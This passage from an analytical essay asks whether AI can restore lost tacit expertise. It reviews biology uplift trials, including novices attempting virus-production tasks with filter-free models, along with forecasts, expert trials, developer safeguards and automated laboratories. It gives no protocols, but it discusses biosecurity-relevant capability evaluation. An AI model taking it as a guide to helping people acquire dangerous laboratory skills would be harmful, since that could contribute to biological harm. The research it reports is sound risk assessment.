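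Civilian nuclear plants have the same problem on a larger scale. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Diablo Canyon power plant in California has about two billion pages of documents, and a manager there estimated that staff spend 15,000 hours a year searching them, the equivalent of seven or eight full-time employees. A problem with a single valve once led to a six-month investigation. Axios' *The Nuclear Industry Has a New AI Tool* (2026) reports that Atomic Canyon, which developed an AI search tool for the plant, is now launching an assistant for nuclear workers more widely.

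Better searching saves time, but building expertise takes much longer than finding documents. A Los Alamos physicist quoted in *Transforming Learning* (Gibson, 2026) says a weapons designer still needs 5 to 10 years to become truly productive. The laboratory estimates that a new online collection of material saves each newcomer to one warhead program 55 hours of searching, which is about half of one per cent of the roughly 10,000 hours in five years of full-time work. The figures come from different jobs, and a good chatbot might save much more time than an organised reading list. But even though new designers at Los Alamos have the archive and the veterans, the laboratory still puts them through a three-year course that takes up to 20 hours a week.

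Kritter (2026), who runs the division that looks after the archive, says in *The Knowledge Issue* that the teams at Rocky Flats documented every process in detail and that their records now lead to better decisions. He also says that some lessons can't be found in manuals or databases, and that people have to pass these on deliberately.

### Asking the people who still know

Los Alamos relies mostly on people for knowledge that someone still has but nobody has recorded. Gibson reports that in eight years a small team has made more than 100 video recordings of staff, many of whom were close to retirement. Ron Cosimi, who used to direct nuclear tests, says that knowledge in those days "went from one brain to another, and now a lot of it is gone."

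A model could help with such interviews by comparing an expert's account with the files and suggesting questions about anything that doesn't match. The tutoring study suggests also looking at what experts did in real cases, as well as asking them for general rules. Someone who watches a grandmother bake ten times can write down how much flour she uses, even if she can only say that she adds "enough".

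Raytheon could still call the engineers who had built the Stinger, and a language model might have helped them teach. Forty years later, none of those engineers would have been available. AI therefore seems more useful for preventing the loss of tacit knowledge than for reversing it, and it would help most in programs that have not yet closed.

### Looking for what nobody knew

Searches and interviews cannot recover knowledge that the original staff never had, as with Fogbank. In such cases, a model could only help people investigate. *When AI Meets Fusion* (Gibson, 2026) describes a Los Alamos physicist who is training language models to identify new ideas in fusion research. This is a goal rather than a result, but it shows that the laboratory wants these models to do more than search.

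There is an old philosophical dispute about whether this kind of search can work without tacit knowledge. Polanyi argued that people can't even recognise a good problem without some unspoken sense of what the solution will be like. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, replied that they need only a way to produce possible answers and a test to identify the right one. Chuma and colleagues think recent AI systems for mathematics mostly support Simon's view, since these systems use a model to propose answers and a checker to determine which are correct.

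Simon's method is much slower when the test is an experiment. Nobody has ever known why the family's pipes keep freezing. If there were twenty possible causes and each took a week to check, checking them in random order would take about ten and a half weeks on average. If a model could place the true cause among the first four, the average would fall to about two and a half weeks, even though the model could not identify the cause and the family would still have to do the checking.

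But if the neighbour's chimney isn't on the list, the family's pipes will still be frozen after all twenty weeks. A model with broad knowledge might be more likely than the family to think of the chimney, or it might just add another thirty wrong causes.

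## What trials of AI assistance have measured

Researchers can study whether words convey know-how by giving people a language model and seeing what they can do with it. Almost all published trials of this kind are in biology, where volunteers can practise on harmless materials. In some trials participants answer written questions, while in others they work in a laboratory for days or weeks. The two kinds of trial have given very different results.

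### Written questions about unwritten knowledge

AI developers test their models with questions about tacit knowledge. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, described two kinds of question in early 2025. The tacit knowledge questions were meant to be obscure to anyone outside the field, so that a person would have to know specialists or track down a paper's authors to answer them. The troubleshooting questions were meant to be answerable only by people who had tried the procedure themselves.

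Multiple-choice questions test knowledge that somebody has already put into words. In Collins's terms, they mostly test relational tacit knowledge, which people could write down but usually haven't. A high score still matters because it means a model can supply information that people once needed the right contacts to get. But these questions barely test bodily skill or teamwork. A learner driver could correctly answer on a written test that a car shudders just before it stalls, and still stall the car when driving.

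Written questions also don't test one of the hardest parts of troubleshooting, which is noticing a problem and describing it accurately. An expert has already done this when writing the question, but a beginner in a laboratory may not realise that anything is wrong.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on a test of troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's newest flagship model scored about 61% on the same test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), published in December. The model scored about three percentage points higher than its predecessor, and SecureBio found no distinct step change in its biological capabilities overall.

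If these questions measured every obstacle beginners face, beginners with a chatbot should have been able to do expert laboratory work since 2025.

### Novices at a desk

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on eight sets of biology problems that can be done at a desk. Ten participants without a scientific background answered written questions over two months, sometimes with language models and sometimes with only the internet. The other 47 could program, and most of them did one long computer task, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

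Novices who used language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices who had only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert scores. That comparison was unfair to the experts, who had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and couldn't use AI.

The models often did better alone than the novices did with them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people did not get as much from the models as they could have. The result also suggests that much of the measured gain came from the models' knowledge rather than the novices' own. A novice could score well by copying a good answer without learning anything, or lose marks by distrusting a good answer and changing it. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also testing the model alone. To find out whether the novices had learned anything, researchers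 would have to test them on similar questions without the models.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of laboratory work so far. Active Site, a nonprofit, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. A statistician randomly assigned 77 to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

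The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions, about a month of full-time work. They had a fully equipped laboratory and five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus. They received safety training and a four-hour course on using language models, but no instruction in laboratory techniques. The group with AI assistance could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them.

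The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Hong and colleagues registered it before the trial started, so they couldn't choose a more favorable one afterwards.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the easiest core task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed the easiest core task, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

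On the main measure, uplift was about 0.79 (5.2 divided by 6.6), so the group with models did slightly worse. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Results on the easiest core task give more support to the view that models can help. The difference between the full groups fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but the difference among regular attenders was significant. The group with models also finished this task about six days sooner on average. But this was one of several secondary comparisons, and making several makes it more likely that one will look significant by chance.

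More than half of the novices in the internet group, who had neither a model nor a mentor, succeeded at this task. Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. The result supports SecureBio's view that some laboratory skills take a beginner only weeks to learn.

Both groups said YouTube was their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. That makes sense for somatic skill, since a video can show how an expert's hands move. But the finding may not apply to lost crafts, because a secret program that closed decades ago would have left no such videos on YouTube.

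### Why so few completions leave the answer open

Only nine people completed the core tasks. If two more people with models and two fewer without them had finished, the completion rates would have been 7.8% and 3.9%, and models would have appeared to double a novice's chances.

The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the results are compatible with models reducing success by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the much lower rates they observed, they estimate that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

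Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI assistance would make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of at least some benefit. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it uses much more of the evidence.

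The researchers also tracked how far people got before they stopped. For 21 of the 22 stages they monitored, the share of people who reached the stage was higher in the group with models. This might mean that more of that group would have finished in a longer trial. Or the models might mainly have helped people get started, and they would have become stuck later anyway. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably concludes that the trial gives some confidence that there was no large effect, along with signs of a modest one.

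Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped. People who used the models more weren't noticeably more successful on the easiest core task, and 40% of the participants with models never gave one a picture. Hong and colleagues say better-trained users might have done better.

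### A smaller trial at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study in which ten Los Alamos employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory attempted the same harmless three-day task. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and five had only the internet. On the first attempt, three of the five with o1 succeeded, compared with one of the five without it.

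This apparent threefold uplift is very weak evidence. If the model had made no difference and four of the ten people were going to succeed anyway, there was about a 26% chance that at least three of them would be in the model's group. An expert also helped people who got stuck, so the trial did not measure what participants could do alone. The results for two attempts are harder to use because the paper reports three successes in the internet group, but its counts add up to two.

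The observations of how people used the model are more useful than the success rates. In early sessions, volunteers used a version with vision and voice, but many found it distracting and went back to text. It also gave confident instructions that didn't match the laboratory machines in the room. This is the problem with local conditions that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes. The version in the main study seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

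Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that very few people can complete without AI, because a model can't help much with a task that most people can already do. The larger trial shows the risk in this advice, which is that researchers learn very little from the success rates if hardly anyone in either group succeeds. Romero-Severson and colleagues also recommend using a hard task in several parts, with a result for each part, which would help with both problems.

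### What forecasters had expected

Before the results of the larger trial came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report their answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Share completing all three core tasks | Internet only | With models |
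|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Most forecasters expected both the novices and the models to do better than they did. The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, even for people without AI. Perhaps they had forgotten how hard their work is for a beginner, just as the experts in Collins's laser study didn't realise what their visitors needed to hear. But there were only 17 virologists, and statistical tests showed no clear difference between their forecasts and everybody else's.

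After seeing the results, forecasters slightly reduced their median estimate of the chance of a very large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected 7% of novices with models to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These are modest increases, considering how quickly models have improved on written tests. The forecasters made these predictions before anyone had published a detailed study of the models' advice.

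### Bad advice or unskilled hands

Many people took the trial as confirmation that novices lack hands-on skill. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) checked this explanation for SecureBio and RAND in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They compared participants' conversations with the models against the participants' laboratory notebooks.

The researchers concentrated on one task that began with choices people could make at a computer, before they did any work by hand. According to the original records, 56 of the 60 people who asked for materials asked for the right ones, but only 12 completed the task. The other 44 who asked for the right materials seemed to have known what to do but been unable to do it.

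According to the notebooks, many people had asked for the right materials along with wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had made choices that could have worked, so up to 41% of those with a workable plan succeeded, rather than the 21% that the original records implied. The models had often given incorrect advice.

As with the poor piece of sapphire in Glasgow, failure that looked like missing skill was at least partly due to wrong information.

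The 41% probably overestimates how many of the others could have succeeded with good advice, because people who made workable choices despite the models' errors may also have been more careful in the laboratory. And 17 of the 29 still failed, whether from lack of skill, lack of time or further bad advice. The reanalysis therefore makes hands-on skill a smaller part of the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

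It also doesn't show that people did worse with a model than they would have without one. People in the internet group had to make the same choices without a model, and uplift depends on the difference between the groups.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered most. The older models were also much worse at handling badly written questions, which is a serious weakness in an adviser to beginners. A new trial could therefore find more uplift, but the size of the increase is hard to predict because people who get past one obstacle with better advice might get stuck on the next.

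No public trial has yet repeated the experiment with 2026 models. METR, where one of the trial's senior authors works, reports that the original cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that developers released four new leading models while it was running. METR recommends running such trials about every six months and thinks the main difficulty is finding people who can organise them.

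### Choosing what to try next

Much of an experienced scientist's value lies in deciding which experiment to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested whether AI agents can make such decisions, using 20 tasks taken from the records of biology laboratories. The researchers gave each agent everything the laboratory had known at the time, except what it decided. They marked the agent's recommendation against 20 to 22 criteria based on the laboratory's decision.

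This trial comes closest to testing how a model works with an archive, because the records were unlikely to be on the internet and nobody told the agents which documents mattered.

The two best agents, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. Across all five agents tested, the pass rate was 47% for criteria about identifying what something was, but only 21% for criteria that required choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

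Reilly and colleagues then picked five important decisions that every agent had got wrong. For each, they added one sentence that pointed GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had, without giving the answer, and it got all five right. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it.

This suggests that a few surviving veterans could be even more useful to a government with an archive if it also has a model. A retired specialist who has forgotten the details may still remember which of two measurements to trust, and one such remark, which nobody else would know to make, might be enough for the model. But Reilly and colleagues wrote their hints after seeing the right answers, whereas a veteran would sometimes point to the wrong evidence. They also ran each hinted task only once.

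The test also counts the laboratory's decision as correct, although another good laboratory might have chosen differently. The company that built the test sells this kind of data to AI developers, so it benefits if current models appear to need more of it.

Other new tests cover more routine judgement. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks in which models interpret raw experimental data. According to DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), OpenAI compiled the tasks, which include microscope images and instrument readings, from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. Older tests often used the tidy pictures that scientists select for publication. Real data are messier, and often the most experienced person is the one who can tell a strange result from a spoiled sample. OpenAI reports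 that GPT-6 Astra improved on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but that models still fall short in some respects.

OpenAI has also begun to test whether a model can predict unpublished experimental results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the test, Bio-Probe, which uses 21 private results from seven academics. The model reads about an experiment and estimates the probability that it will support a given hypothesis. A model that did this well could reduce the number of experiments a team needs when the original staff never knew why their process worked, as with Fogbank. But 21 results are too few to measure the ability precisely.

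### Trained biologists and developers' judgements

A government restarting a program would hire trained people, so trials with experts should be more relevant to it than trials with novices. So far these trials have mostly measured written answers and plans.

In January 2024, OpenAI reported a trial with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. With access to GPT-4, the biologists scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. A RAND exercise the same year also found no significant difference between plans that people wrote with and without a model.

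Models have probably become more helpful since 2024. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a difficult and dangerous biological project. Those with the model earned an average of 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. None of the plans was fully workable. Earlier trials used different tasks and marking schemes, so their scores can't be compared directly with these.

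The 2024 results suggest that experts gain more than novices, perhaps because they can recognise bad advice and ask better questions, but the customer-support study found that newer workers gained most. The reliability of the advice may explain the difference. The support assistant had learned from thousands of successful conversations about similar problems, so beginners could usually follow it safely. When a model is often wrong, users need to know enough to catch its mistakes.

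No trial of experts doing practical laboratory work seems to have been published. METR says such trials would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. Evidence from scientists' ordinary work is only a partial substitute. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but that it helps them less in the laboratory. This fits the contrast between Zhang and colleagues' results and those of the laboratory trials.

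Developers have to decide how to treat a new model before such evidence exists. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's own trials with novices contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safety rules in 2025. As a precaution, OpenAI began treating a new model as highly capable in biology in July 2025, although it had no definite evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published in October for a model intended for life scientists, includes tests of laboratory troubleshooting, special biological and chemical safeguards, and "trust-based access".

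A company's decision to add safeguards reflects how much risk it will accept under uncertainty, and should not be treated as a measurement of what its model can do. The decision can be sensible even if the model turns out to give little practical help. METR argues that companies should build safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because good safeguards take months to develop.

### What the trials say about lost expertise

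The table shows how much of the question the published trials have covered.

| People | Written work | Laboratory or workshop practice |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Large gains | Small or uncertain gains with models from 2024 and 2025 |
| Trained specialists | Little gain in 2024, clearer gains by 2026 | No published trial |
| Former practitioners of a lapsed craft | No published trial | No published trial |

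The part of the table that matters most to the government with the archive is empty. The novices in these trials were learning techniques that thousands of people use every day. Textbooks, videos and scientific papers describe those techniques, and the models had presumably learned from many of those sources. Suppliers still sell everything the participants needed, and Active Site provided it for them.

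A lapsed craft would be harder for both groups. The group without a model would have fewer useful pages to find, and the model would have learned less about the craft in training. Uplift could therefore be larger or smaller than it was for the novices. It might be larger if an archive is too big for people to search, but if the missing knowledge was never in the archive, both groups might fail equally.

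The trials also tested people individually. Participants in Hong and colleagues' study worked alone and didn't have to coordinate with a machinist or persuade a sceptical manager. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about collective tacit knowledge, which may be the hardest kind to restore. They also can't settle the dispute over whether people can put all tacit knowledge into words, because a novice who succeeds may have learned from instructions, practice or both.

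Most novices in the laboratory failed even though they had models that could outscore virologists on written questions, so a model's success on expert questions does not make its user an expert. Many of these novices had bad information, which better models can fix, so not every failure was due to a lack of manual skill.

### A trial with a craft that has lapsed

Researchers could test recovery directly without going anywhere near weapons. Suppose a pottery closed thirty years ago, and nobody has since managed to reproduce its best-known glaze. Its workshop notebooks and some of its bowls survive, and a few of its potters are still alive. Researchers could recruit teams of working potters, give each team copies of the notebooks and a few old bowls, and randomly assign the teams to four groups:

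| | No language model | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| No contact with the retired potters | Notebooks and bowls only | Notebooks, bowls and model |
| Ten hours with the retired potters | Notebooks, bowls and potters | Notebooks, bowls, potters and model |

Judges who didn't know which team had made which bowl would compare the new bowls with the originals. The researchers would also record how many attempts, how much time and how much money each team needed. Before the trial, they would ask the model about the glaze without showing it the notebooks, to check that it hadn't already learned the answer from the internet.

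If teams with the model but no potters did as well as teams with potters but no model, that would be strong evidence against the sceptical argument, at least for this craft. If the model helped only the teams that could also talk to the potters, a government would need to use it while its veterans were still alive. If every team failed, even those with potters, the original glaze might have depended on something nobody at the pottery knew about.

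At the end, the researchers would take the model away and ask the teams for another batch of the glaze. This would show whether the teams had regained the skill or had been relying on the model as a substitute for it. None of the laboratory trials included this check.

The trial would have to be fairly large. If 30% of teams would succeed without the model and 60% with it, the researchers would need about 42 teams in each group, or 84 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Counting attempts and scoring how close each bowl came would give useful results with fewer teams, and would protect the trial against the shortage of completions that Hong and colleagues had.

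One pottery also couldn't represent every lapsed craft, so a cheaper design would create many small lapses on purpose. Researchers could have teams spend several months mastering an unfamiliar craft and taking notes, then break the teams up and give the notes to new teams, half of which would also have a model. Having watched the original teams work, the researchers would know much of what was missing from the notes and could see which gaps the model filled. A lapse of a few months can't reproduce decades of retirements and vanished suppliers, but it would show whether a model can recover know-how that a team never wrote down.

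## Making lost skill unnecessary through standard equipment and automation

If a pottery team could make the old glaze only with a model's help, it would not have regained the lost skill, but a customer who just wanted the bowls might not care. The model would be a substitute for the skill. Civilian laboratories have made this kind of substitution many times, usually by buying a machine to do the work.

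### How skill gets built into equipment

PCR, a method for copying DNA, once needed a technician with exceptional manual skill. Laboratory staff today still need training on their laboratory's machine, but as Dennis points out, they don't need to have studied with Kary Mullis, who invented the method.

Particle accelerators have a similar history. Early cyclotron builders often needed help from Berkeley, but today a company can buy a synchrotron, a more sophisticated accelerator, to make computer chips.

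To build a skill into equipment, somebody first has to work out which parts of the skilled performance matter. Engineers then design a machine that does those parts the same way every time, and suppliers sell standard ingredients for it. Coffee pods did this for espresso. A barista has to judge how finely to grind the beans and how firmly to press them, but the owner of a pod machine doesn't, because the factory has already ground and pressed the coffee.

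Some of the skill has only moved to other people. The pod company still employs people who understand coffee, and somebody has to repair the machines. If the company closes, the machine's owner will have no pods and won't know how to make espresso without them. Users also still do some of the work, as Collins and Ribeiro found with the bread machine.

Even so, the tacit knowledge that a task needs can change. Losing the technician who was unusually skilled at PCR would once have stopped a laboratory's PCR work, but today it would hardly matter. If ordinary equipment now does part of the work, a list of everything people have forgotten about an old craft will overstate how hard it is to get the same result.

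PCR was an unusually good candidate for automation, though, because so many laboratories wanted it. Companies have little reason to design a machine for a craft that nobody practises, since it would have no customers. AI could change this if it let general-purpose equipment do unusual jobs.

### Laboratories that run overnight

An autonomous laboratory combines robots with AI that interprets the results and chooses the next experiment. One of the best known is the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes and tests new materials. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) reports that the A-Lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher.

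The A-Lab still depends on people. When a rack jams or a sample spills, work stops, and the robots can't always reset themselves. A graduate student then gets an alert, checks the laboratory's cameras remotely and tries to fix the problem. Early on, the team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

People also have to check the results, so running experiments 100 times faster doesn't necessarily speed up discovery as much. In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside scientists questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction followed.

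Setting up an autonomous laboratory also takes specialists, because instruments from different makers don't normally work together. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) tries to reduce this work with an AI agent that turns a scientist's plain-language request into instructions for the machines. The agent succeeded at the first attempt 97% of the time, but in simulated laboratories, where mechanical faults such as a jammed rack are much less likely.

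Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026) introduces a common way for AI agents to operate laboratory and factory equipment. Anthropic says the standard cuts the time needed to connect instruments from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Forlini's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard* (2026) reported that only a handful of companies had access when the standard came out in August.

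The review *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes autonomous laboratories as some of the clearest cases of language models affecting the physical world, but only within set-ups that engineers have carefully limited. Language models make the equipment easier to direct, but they "inherit rather than replace" the underlying engineering.

### Agents that diagnose their own mistakes

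Good technicians are valuable largely because they can work out what went wrong. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this skill at Google, in which AI agents controlled a laboratory robot and were given the deliberately simple task of measuring mixtures of food colouring and water.

In one trial, the measurements were wrong. The agent gave poor mixing as a possible explanation, but a human operator had to watch the video to find the physical cause. The agent then revised the procedure, and the results came close to the correct values.

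In another trial, one of the robot's eight dispensing channels seemed to deliver too little dye. The agent designed a comparison and showed that this channel was accurate and the other seven were delivering too much. People had told it only which problems were worth solving. This result is impressive because SecureBio estimates that a person needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. But many experiments are slower, more expensive and harder to measure than a test with coloured water.

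The Google team also had agents write up their findings for a successor working on different mixtures. One successor's error was less than a fifth of its predecessor's. In a second pair, where each agent could run only one round of experiments, the successor did slightly worse than its predecessor. The notes seem to have helped when the successor could also learn from its own results, although two pairs are too few to be sure.

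Automated laboratories could also leave better records than laboratories run by people. Google's system records video, instrument readings and every command. Delley and colleagues want the same record to include experts' corrections, which they say would capture "tacit laboratory know-how". The laser builders in Collins's study forgot to mention where a part had to go, but a video would have shown it. Such a record might even preserve a condition that nobody knew was important, if a camera or sensor picked it up.

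Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes work with more than coloured water, in which agents and robots found proteins that bind tightly to cancer targets.

### Robots that use ordinary equipment

Most laboratory automation relies on special machines, but *BioAgent* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-armed robot that used a pipette and other tools made for human hands. The system compared each new task with the skills the robot already had, and people taught the robot any skills it lacked. The researchers ran two routine tasks 50 times with automatic recovery, which let the robot retry a step or put things back in position, and 50 times without it.

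| | First task | Second task |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20 | 31 |
| Completed without automatic recovery | 54% | 40% |
| Completed with automatic recovery | 66% | 58% |
| Skills the robot had to learn or revise | 20 | 7 |
| Human demonstrations used | 180 | 54 |
| Human time | 360 minutes | 114 minutes |

These completion rates are low for routine work, but three rival systems that the researchers adapted to the same robot never finished the first task. The second task needed much less teaching because the robot could reuse 17 skills unchanged.

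The robot was much better at single steps than at whole tasks. It succeeded 84% to 100% of the time on each of 25 skills, and 96.9% on average. If each step succeeds with probability p and the steps are independent, the chance of completing n steps in a row is:

p^n

With p = 0.969, this gives about 53% for 20 steps and 38% for 31, very close to the results without recovery. A 100-step job would succeed only about 4% of the time. To finish such a job nine times out of ten without recovery, the robot would need to get each step right about 99.9% of the time. Small improvements in reliability and the ability to recover from mistakes therefore matter a great deal in long jobs.

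In a separate set of runs with recovery, 33 attempts failed. Poor alignment or contact caused 16 of these failures, which suggests that somatic skill is still a weakness for robots. Another eight came from timing or transitions between steps.

The robot also needed teachers who could do the job. A potter close to retirement could spend a day guiding a robot's arms, and the robot might keep the skill for as long as somebody maintained the machine. If the pottery had been closed for thirty years, somebody might have to reinvent the technique before anyone could demonstrate it. Robots that learn from demonstrations are better at preserving a skill than at recovering one. An agent that experiments for itself, like Google's, could do some of the reinventing, but mainly where attempts are cheap and success is easy to measure.

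### Faster research, slower experiments

*AI in Science*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), shows that AI has affected scientists' ordinary work unevenly. The 637 scientists it surveyed said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research.

But about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested ideas. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the time saved checking its output. The survey recruited people through online panels, so it may include too many keen AI users, and their estimates of time saved may be too high for scientists in general.

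Scientists' requests to ChatGPT are consistent with this. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages.

Suppose a project takes four months of desk work and six months of bench work. If AI did all the desk work instantly, the project would still take six months, making it only about 1.7 times as fast. Better reasoning would save no more time unless it also reduced the number of experiments or the time each one took.

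In protein design, for example, Claude designed proteins to bind to 15 targets and succeeded for 14 of them, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. Two outside companies made and tested the designs, and Anthropic notes that such testing still takes weeks. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI does nearly every computer-based task better than people, and argues that the scarce things in science would then be physical evidence, validation, trust and the authority to make decisions.

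### What could keep skill necessary

Even if all these results hold, automation may not make skilled people unnecessary, because machines need upkeep. The A-Lab replaced some bench work with building and repairing robots, which also takes skill. The need for that skill may shrink. Anthropic says that agents using its hardware standard can sometimes recover from equipment errors by themselves. Recovery added 12 and 18 percentage points to BioAgent's completion rates, but retrying a step is much easier than replacing a worn part.

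Automation also tends to reach common tasks first. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that researchers can automate only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. He added that automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive. *LabEvolver* (2026), another system for laboratory agents, depends on skills and safety rules that people wrote, which may limit it in unfamiliar operations or new kinds of failure.

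If robots took less human time to teach, rarer tasks could become worth automating. BioAgent's second task took less than a third as much human time as its first, but 19 of the 24 skills in the second task had also appeared in the first. An obscure craft would probably share fewer skills with the robot's earlier tasks, so the time saved would be smaller.

Many people will use automated laboratories as customers rather than owners, so the companies that run them will have a chance to screen orders. Delley and colleagues propose building this screening into the software that controls the machines, which would send certain requests to a biosecurity review before any work began. Better automation could weaken this safeguard if automated services spread faster than the checks do, or strengthen it, since an automated laboratory can keep a complete record of what each customer asked for. The outcome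 depends largely on what companies choose to do and what governments require.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley raises what may be the hardest problem, which is joining many stages into a working whole. Likewise, someone who buys an excellent oven, dishwasher and till to open a restaurant still has to hire people, plan a menu and get hot food to the right table at the right time.

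AI can help with some of this coordination. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) contrasts science as a craft, which people learn through apprenticeship, with a pipeline in which agents handle each stage and people supervise. If agents pass work to one another reliably, a project may need less of the transactional knowledge that specialists build by working together. But an organisation also has to decide what to fund, whom to believe and who is responsible when something goes wrong. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that economic and legal friction, as well as physical limits, will hold back AI scientists.

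### Earlier predictions of de-skilling

"De-skilling" is the idea that a new technology lets untrained people do what once took experts. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley traces warnings about it back to the 1980s. People gave these warnings when new technologies emerged, including synthetic biology, DNA synthesis and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. She thinks they were wrong to treat access to technology as the main obstacle.

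The predictions were partly right, because PCR and other techniques did become easy. But it was a mistake to infer that a whole project would become easy because one technique had. A project also needs many other techniques and people who can plan, diagnose problems and combine the results of each step, and a better machine for copying DNA doesn't replace them.

Drug researchers have had a similar argument. In 2007 Andy Grove, the former head of the chipmaker Intel, complained that drug companies lacked the urgency of the semiconductor industry. The chemist Derek Lowe later coined the term "Andy Grove Fallacy" for the assumption that people can learn how an evolved system works as fast as they can improve one they built.

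Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, basically agrees with Lowe that biology is much more complex than computer chips, but thinks AI differs from earlier tools because it can help people understand that complexity. Buntz (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude can run science experiments now*, reports that Amodei also said "we don't know for sure". Lotte Bjerre Knudsen, who helped develop Ozempic and Wegovy, expected people to listen to Lowe for perhaps another ten years.

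AI might differ from earlier technologies, which mostly made one technique easier and left planning and diagnosis to people. AI agents now do some planning and diagnosis themselves, so the failure of past predictions is only moderate evidence against this one. But most of the measured gains so far are in work at a computer, and the physical work still needs teachers, repairs and a lot of patience.

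Researchers could track the change by recording how many hours of expert help a robot needs for each new civilian task. If the hours keep falling even for tasks unlike any the robot has done before, AI is removing the need for skill in a way that PCR machines never did. If they fall only for tasks similar to earlier ones, AI will have made common work easier, as earlier technologies did, but done much less for rare crafts.
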